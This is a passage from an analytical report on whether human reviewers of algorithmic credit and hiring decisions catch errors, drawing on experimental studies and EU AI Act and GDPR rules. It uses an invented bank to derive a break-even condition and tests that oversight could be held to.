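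Conference slides titled *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list AI decision-making among the topics of the joint guidelines. The guidelines could therefore clarify when oversight by someone who meets the AI Act's requirements also counts as meaningful human involvement under the GDPR. This would help a bank plan its procedures, but the guidelines would not bind the Court of Justice, which could still find that the bank's refusals are solely automated.

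## Whether human overseers catch errors, and whether explanations help them

Human oversight helps an applicant only if the overseer can tell the system's wrong recommendations from its right ones and overrides only the wrong ones. The abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act make this possible but do not guarantee it. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance.

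Suppose the invented bank's model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a loan officer reviews every case. If the officer corrects 60 of the 100 errors but also reverses 10% of the correct recommendations, the review adds 90 new errors. The bank then makes 870 right decisions, fewer than the model would have made alone. A more accurate model leaves less room for mistaken overrides. If the model is right about 980 applicants and the officer still catches 60% of the errors, the review corrects 12 decisions. The bank then makes fewer right decisions than the model alone if the officer wrongly reverses more than 12 of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 1.2%.

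These sums count all errors equally, although the law treats some as more serious. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it might be worth losing some accuracy to stop refusals based on ethnic origin, provided the officer catches those refusals in particular.

### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI's help. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium).

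People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), and slightly worse still when the task was to choose among fixed options, as a loan officer does (−0.27). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

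A bank usually adopts a scoring model because it predicts repayment better than the bank's staff do. On this evidence, letting staff override the model would tend to make decisions less accurate. The AI in these experiments dates from 2023 at the latest, and newer systems are better than people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, such losses of accuracy should now be more common. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the average result is a poor guide to any one office.

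### Lending and recruitment professionals

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany took part.

The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay after it had tripled. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

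About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic the AI used, so a professional using the generic AI might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers had also warned the generic AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

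Neither the grades nor the warning changed how often people followed the AI. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and rated the two equally fair.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the chosen applicant | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
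| Lending: if the professional had always followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: if the professional had always followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and AI assistance did not improve their choices. The figures for always following the AI are probably too high, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same applicants.

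The AI affected who got the money and the jobs. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, but its effect on women is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the generic AI led to discrimination against women. The longer report's detailed analysis finds this discrimination mainly among male professionals, and otherwise a smaller preference for women than without AI.

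Gaudeul and colleagues reasonably conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, but their experiment gave the overseers little chance to prevent it. The researchers deliberately limited the models to facts that the professionals also saw, so the professionals had no additional information, such as a bank statement or a conversation with the applicant, to check the score against. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do.

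The professionals also had a financial reason to accept discrimination, because following the generic AI's advice would have earned them more than following the fair AI's. A real bank could create the same conflict by rewarding its officers for loans that are repaid. The interviewees said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. An overseer may therefore notice that a recommendation is discriminatory and still have no reason to reject it.

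### Officials who follow advice selectively

An overseer who rejects some recommendations may be rejecting the wrong ones. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants played Dutch school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written assessment and a numerical score that was supposedly 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe.

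Among 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the score when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 11.9% when they thought human experts had. A second study with 904 people also found no significant difference. This is evidence that people do not defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but it does not show that they overrule algorithms wisely. The task had no right answer, and if the score really had been 95% accurate, most participants may have let the wrong teacher go.

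In the second study, the researchers gave some of the low-scoring teachers a Moroccan surname. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score in 12.3% of those cases, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. This is not strong evidence, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the expected direction. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts made no significant difference.

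The opposite happened when 1,345 civil servants did the task in February 2021. They followed the score for 5.0% of teachers with a Moroccan surname and 8.3% of those with a Dutch one. They were also less likely to follow an algorithm (4.8%) than human experts (8.6%). The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used an algorithm that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can change behaviour. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not, but a paragraph of instructions is a much weaker warning than a national scandal.

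Real decisions provide better evidence of selective reliance among officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who had to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants awaiting trial. The judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Such selective overrides can make a process discriminatory even if the scores are fair.

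### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations of the system's reasons. This result is an average across studies, and explanations helped in some of them and did harm in others.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) used tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so participants could gain nothing by following the AI blindly. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some of them also saw an explanation, either a highlighted passage for the reviews or a short argument for the law school questions.

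Among people who had the AI's help, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations did make people more accurate when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and law school questions. In both cases, people became more willing to agree with the AI. Explanations designed to justify an answer tend to make wrong answers look better too. Explanations written by a human expert helped no more than the AI's, which suggests that the quality of the explanations was not the problem.

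Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those particular reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to trust it less.

Explanations can also fail because people do not read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its researchers wrongly assumed participants would read every explanation in detail. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* analysed 409 written comments on how people had used the AI. Only 17 mentioned using the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 mentioned using it to read faster.

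### Explanations that make checking easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

Five studies tested this with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

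The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the largest mazes, which were very tedious to solve by hand. The estimated reduction in overreliance was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale in the largest mazes, compared with 0.16 in the small ones, where the true effect could easily have been zero. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path but were no better than no explanation. When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

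Participants also accepted fewer wrong AI answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward, not an unavoidable feature of human thinking.

The maze results are encouraging, but few loan decisions can be checked from the explanation alone, as a maze solution can. A path proves that the answer is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and shows that something is wrong if it crosses one. The sum 15 + 4 − 6 = 13 allows no comparable check. The officer has to look at the CV of the nurse with fifteen years at another hospital to see that the sum is misleading in her case.

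A bank officer can spot a typing error in seconds if the screen shows "2 years in job" next to an employment contract dated six years ago. A list of inputs would therefore help the bank's overseers catch wrong data, provided they have the documents in front of them, but it would do much less to help them spot a poor rule.

### Learning from results

Another possible reason for the disappointing results is that most participants never learned whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions that gave people the correct answer after each case.

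When people received explanations but no such feedback, humans and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), but that estimate is based on 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only if people can find out when to believe them.

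This is plausible but unproven, because none of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, and those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* is also a counterexample. Its participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve their accuracy.

A bank would find it hard to provide this kind of feedback, because it takes years to learn whether a borrower repays, and the bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. An officer who wrongly confirms the refusal of the nurse's application will therefore never hear about the mistake, while one who wrongly overrides a refusal may well hear about it when the borrower defaults. Over time, officers could learn to leave refusals in place, including wrong ones.

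### Newer systems and newer designs

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have not overturned the older results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people used AI advice before and after they got extra support. Written and visual explanations made no significant difference to how well people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, and people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

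Oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raises the same problem on a larger scale because there is more to check. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read an agent's list of steps missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A bank that asked its officers whether they liked such a screen would therefore overestimate how much it helped them judge accurately. Self-reports were also a poor guide in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it.

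Recruitment is a particular concern now that language models can rank candidates. The study *No Thoughts Just AI* found that biased hiring recommendations from language models alter people's decisions, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting.

The most promising recent result comes from changing when people see an explanation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's recommendation. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and made final decisions 8% to 20% more accurate. They helped less when people saw them every time, and in one setting they made people with high trust perform worse than with none. A standard warning that a bank puts on every score could have the same problem.

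### Counterfactual and causal explanations for overseers

The experiments above mostly used highlighted text, arguments or grades. Research on counterfactual and causal explanations bears on oversight less directly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether AI models can replace human participants in tests of explanations. It uses as its benchmark human results in which counterfactual explanations ranked first, causal ones second and a control condition last. That ranking does not establish that a loan officer who sees a counterfactual explanation would reject more wrong recommendations.

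However, some results suggest that explanations may encourage overreliance. In *Show Me How* (2025), a chatbot helped people without technical knowledge to understand counterfactuals. The researchers did not measure overreliance, but they saw signs of it among novices, who knew little about the mistakes language models make, while better-informed users were more cautious. In Röber and colleagues' experiment on house prices, people who had seen counterfactual ranges chose the model over their own judgement more often, which helps only when the model is right.

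Counterfactuals also cannot reveal a fact that the model lacks, such as the nurse's earlier career. A causal explanation could do more if it covered facts outside the model, such as how experience in earlier jobs affects repayment. But the bank would have to know those facts first, and it could then use them to improve the model instead.

### Time and rare errors

Time pressure and the rarity of errors probably matter a great deal in offices, though none of these experiments tested either directly. Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory predicts that people will check less when checking takes more effort, and an officer with two and a quarter minutes per file has little time to check anything. But giving people more time may not be enough. In earlier work that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, some participants had to wait before they could see the AI's explanation. Measures like this reduced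 overreliance, but they also led people to reject more correct advice.

The AI was wrong in one in five cases in the maze studies and in about one in six on the beer and book reviews. A bank is unlikely to use a model that is wrong so often. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants read the argument that AI errors are very hard to detect because companies only use AI that is very good at its task. An officer who has confirmed 49 correct scores in a row has little reason to look closely at the fiftieth. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that it is difficult to help people who know that an AI is right most of the time. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how many errors officers would catch at work.

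### From the laboratory to the office

Professionals do not necessarily do better than online workers. The Joint Research Centre's participants had relevant jobs and often years of experience, yet they chose no better than chance. But their knowledge of hiring or lending probably helped them little, because they had to guess how many sums a stranger had solved or how many points a stranger had repaid in a game. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a closer test of expertise, a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

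Real overseers can telephone the applicant, ask a colleague or request another document, which most experiments don't allow. The results on bird photographs suggest that this could matter a lot, because people improved on the AI when they were good at the task themselves. An officer who has talked to the nurse about her career has information that the model lacks, while one who has only the score and the facts behind it is in the same weak position as the Joint Research Centre's participants.

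The way offices use algorithmic advice also changes over time, but most experiments last less than an hour. After Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in 2011, judges released more defendants before trial, as the scores recommended, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. A bank that tested its loan officers only in the month it introduced a model could therefore learn very little about how they would use it two years later.

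## Tests that oversight could be held to

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asked the country's tax administration about the software that selects cases for extra attention. The administration had more than 100 such tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s, and said that more than three quarters of them involved a human. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an annex to a letter sent that August, the AP replied that the administration still had to assess whether this involvement was meaningful. A bank that describes its oversight as "appropriate" under the AI Act also leaves open whether the oversight is meaningful, and assessing that requires deciding what to measure.

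### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means | How the invented bank's loan officer could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The officer can add only five points, and the nurse needs seven |
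| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation and the possible actions | The officer sees the score but not the nurse's CV |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out | After 150 similar files, the officer can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The officer's bonus depends on the number of files closed |

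The first condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Overseers may notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. A bank that capped the officer at five points could not fairly blame the officer for the nurse's refusal.

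Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover much of the first three conditions, but Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions. They give the example of a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict, and training will not resolve that. They also point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. An officer who does not know that "years in job" means only the current job cannot see what is wrong with the nurse's score.

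Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. A bank can still use their conditions to work out where to look for failures.

### What two supervisory authorities look for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) built on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which called for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of that paper into items an organisation can tick off, including a maximum workload per shift, an easily accessible override button, periodic tests of how staff decide without the system, and records of how often reviewers disagree with one another. It also recommends tracking the error detection rate and how often staff override the system.

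The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal compliance test. Many items cover whether a measure exists, so an organisation could tick "maximum workload" even if its limit were 400 files a day. The detection rate is more informative because it measures what reviewers achieve.

AP's guidance puts more weight on what a person adds to the decision. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), has chapters on the human, technology and design, process, and governance. It includes questions about whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data, and on what basis they may depart from it. AP published the final version on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version keeps a four-part framework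 and requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

By that standard, an officer who sees only income, years in the job, debt and the score adds very little. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a stricter standard. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that they thought meaningful intervention impossible if the algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes.

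### When a review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse, and 100 of them are wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000, corrects 40 of the errors and reverses 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. Sixty of the model's errors remain and the officer has added 90, so the bank makes 150 wrong decisions instead of 100.

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the officer corrects, and r the share of right ones that the officer reverses. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

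e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Without the review it would be e, so the review reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × r

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With one error in ten recommendations, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. With one error in fifty, the threshold rises to 49 times. This means more than half of the officer's overrides must be correct, and here only 40 out of 130 were.

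The override rate alone cannot show whether an officer meets this condition, because three officers could each override 13% of the recommendations with very different results.

| Officer | Errors corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer in the example | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| An officer who picks files at random | 13 | 117 | 204 |
| A skilled officer | 90 | 40 | 50 |

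A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have had good reason to trust it or may have stopped thinking for themselves. Requiring a minimum override rate would make matters worse, since officers could meet it by overriding recommendations at random.

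The condition treats all errors as equally harmful. The review would be worth having even with 150 wrong decisions if each error the officer corrected was more than 2.25 times (90 ÷ 40) as harmful as each error the officer added. A bank that relies on this argument should say which errors it considers worse, and by how much, before it sees the results.

### Five measures and their costs

To apply the break-even condition, the bank has to know which recommendations were wrong, but for most refused applicants it never finds out whether they would have repaid. It can partly solve this problem by planting test cases with known answers. Airports do this with software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans and tells screeners at once whether they spotted the threats. The bank could plant a file in which the model counts two years in the job but the employment contract shows six.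 It would also have to plant files that the model got right, or an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Ten planted files in a day of 200 would take about 22 minutes of an officer's time, at two and a quarter minutes each, and someone has to prepare them and make sure that no real person receives a fictional refusal. Small tests are also unreliable. An officer who catches 40% of errors in the long run will catch anywhere from 4 to 12 of 20 planted ones about 96% of the time, so the bank would need to combine results over months. The most serious weakness is that the test covers only mistakes the bank has thought of, so officers might catch every typing error and still miss a case like the nurse's.

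Another option is to have the officer record a judgement before seeing the score. Sterz and colleagues expect this to reduce the influence of the system's answer, and the record would show how often officers change their minds after seeing the score. It takes more of the officer's time, because they have to assess the whole case, but the bank could limit it to one application in ten. An officer who knows the score will follow may write down the first thing that comes to mind. If the model predicts better than the officer, sticking to the first judgement will also make decisions worse.

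Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, because the software can log it. The bank can use short times to detect sham reviews, since four seconds on a file with 30 pages of documents is good evidence that nobody read them. It should not treat long times as proof of quality, because an officer can leave a file open during lunch, which makes even twenty minutes weak evidence that somebody read the documents. Giving officers more time increases wage costs, and how much time they need depends on the case.

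A second officer could also review a sample of finished decisions. The EDPS mentions a rate of 10% as an example and wants samples to include different outcomes. In the example above, the bank would learn most by sampling overrides and confirmations separately. About 35 of 50 overrides would be wrong, compared with three or four of 50 confirmations, so the bank would quickly see that this officer's overrides were the problem. The second officer should not know the first officer's answer and has to be able to recognise the correct one. Sampling comes too late for people if the decisions about them have already taken effect, and it does nothing for anyone outside the sample. If the model fails mainly for a small group, such as nurses who have moved between hospitals, a random sample may contain none of them.

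Finally, the bank can protect officers who disagree with the system. The EDPS describes an employment service in Poland whose advisers could formally override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, had targets that rewarded staff for the number of notices, not for accuracy. In a later checklist, the EDPS calls for reviewers to be able to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal.

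Such protection requires few resources, but a written policy is poor evidence that it works, because managers can apply pressure without writing anything down. Sterz and colleagues warn that paperwork can also discourage overrides, since reviewers who must file a report after each one may avoid overriding when they expect to have trouble explaining it. The bank could ask reviewers for a short reason for a random share of both overrides and confirmations, so that agreeing with the model is no longer the easier choice.

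### Green's case for proof in advance

All of these measures assume that the bank should use the system and only needs to supervise it better. Green (2021) questions that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and concluded that they rely on people for oversight that, on most of the evidence, people cannot reliably provide. In his view, such oversight is worse than useless, because it reassures the public about systems that governments should not be using.

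One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if scores aren't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they are, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

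He also argues that oversight shifts blame downwards. Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked more carefully, but the chief and the technology companies had more control over whether the police used such a system.

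Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be banned. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The algorithm could largely take over decisions that need little judgement if it is trustworthy, and people alone would make decisions that need a lot of judgement if it is not. In cases between these, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist them only if experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would test any proposed human oversight on lay people and then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the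 council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The demand for evidence is persuasive because, under the break-even condition, an agency that has not measured c and r does not know whether its reviewers reduce errors or add to them. But the proposal sets a lower standard for people than for software. Unaided officials keep their role without having to show that they decide well, so a system that would make fewer mistakes could stay out of use for years. The second stage is also hard to apply to a private bank, which has no city council to give approval. Approval by a financial supervisor would be the closest equivalent, but it would involve the public much less.

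The EDPS takes a middle position. It recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment as well as individual oversight, and says organisations should reject some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than supervise them. It also presents Johann Laux's 2023 proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which is designed to allow for failures by overseers. Under it, organisations would rotate supervisors, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of their oversight.

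### A person who can listen

The best argument for having a person review each case is that reviewers can know things the algorithm does not, and can contact the person affected if they need to know more. This has little to do with checking predictions. In one of AP's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected.

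Most of Green's evidence concerns a different task, judging whether a prediction is right. He accepts that some decisions need human judgement about individual circumstances and does not want to remove people from them. The two positions conflict only if an organisation uses the listener as an excuse for a bad system. Being able to talk with the nurse is a good reason to employ a loan officer, but it does not justify a formula that ignores earlier jobs when the bank could have included them.

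Listening also has drawbacks. AP warns that reviewers bring their own biases and that people may not welcome requests for more information. Applicants who present themselves well may also get better results. To check whether the conversation has a purpose, the bank can at least record whether the officer learned a relevant fact that the model lacked and whether that fact could have changed the result. If the officer can add only five points, the nurse's conversation fails the second check, even if the officer is sympathetic.

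### What existing EU rules could support

Authorities and courts could derive several of these tests from existing wording, although the AI Act's provisions will not bind the bank before December 2027.

| Test | Existing basis | What would need a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can change any result | Article 14(4) AI Act ("in any particular situation"); "authority" in Article 26(2) | Nothing |
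| The reviewer considers facts beyond the score | EU guidelines on Article 22 GDPR, which expect reviewers to consider all relevant data | A general duty to contact people who have not asked for a hearing |
| Ordinary reviewers catch planted errors | "Effectively" in Article 14(1), for tests by the provider | A minimum detection rate; regular tests by the deployer |
| The reviewer has enough time | "Support" in Article 26(2) | A fixed number of minutes or files |
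| The reviewer decides before seeing the output | Article 14(4), as one way to counter automation bias | A duty to use this method |
| The reviewer can disagree without being punished | "Authority" in Article 26(2); express protection in the platform work directive | Express protection in other sectors |
| The review leaves fewer errors than the system alone | No clear basis, because oversight only has to aim to reduce risk | The whole test |
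| An outside body approves the oversight before use | No general basis for credit scoring | The whole procedure |

The finished standard on human oversight could supply some of the missing figures, but only for providers. For deployers, the GDPR is the more immediate route. In its letter to the tax administration, AP noted that the regulation requires controllers to document their processing and be able to demonstrate compliance. A bank that relies on human involvement to stay outside Article 22 can therefore expect a supervisory authority to ask for evidence of that involvement, and results from planted cases would be better evidence than a job description.

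If legislators set a minimum detection rate, they would also have to limit wrongful reversals, because an officer can catch most of the model's errors and still fail the break-even condition.
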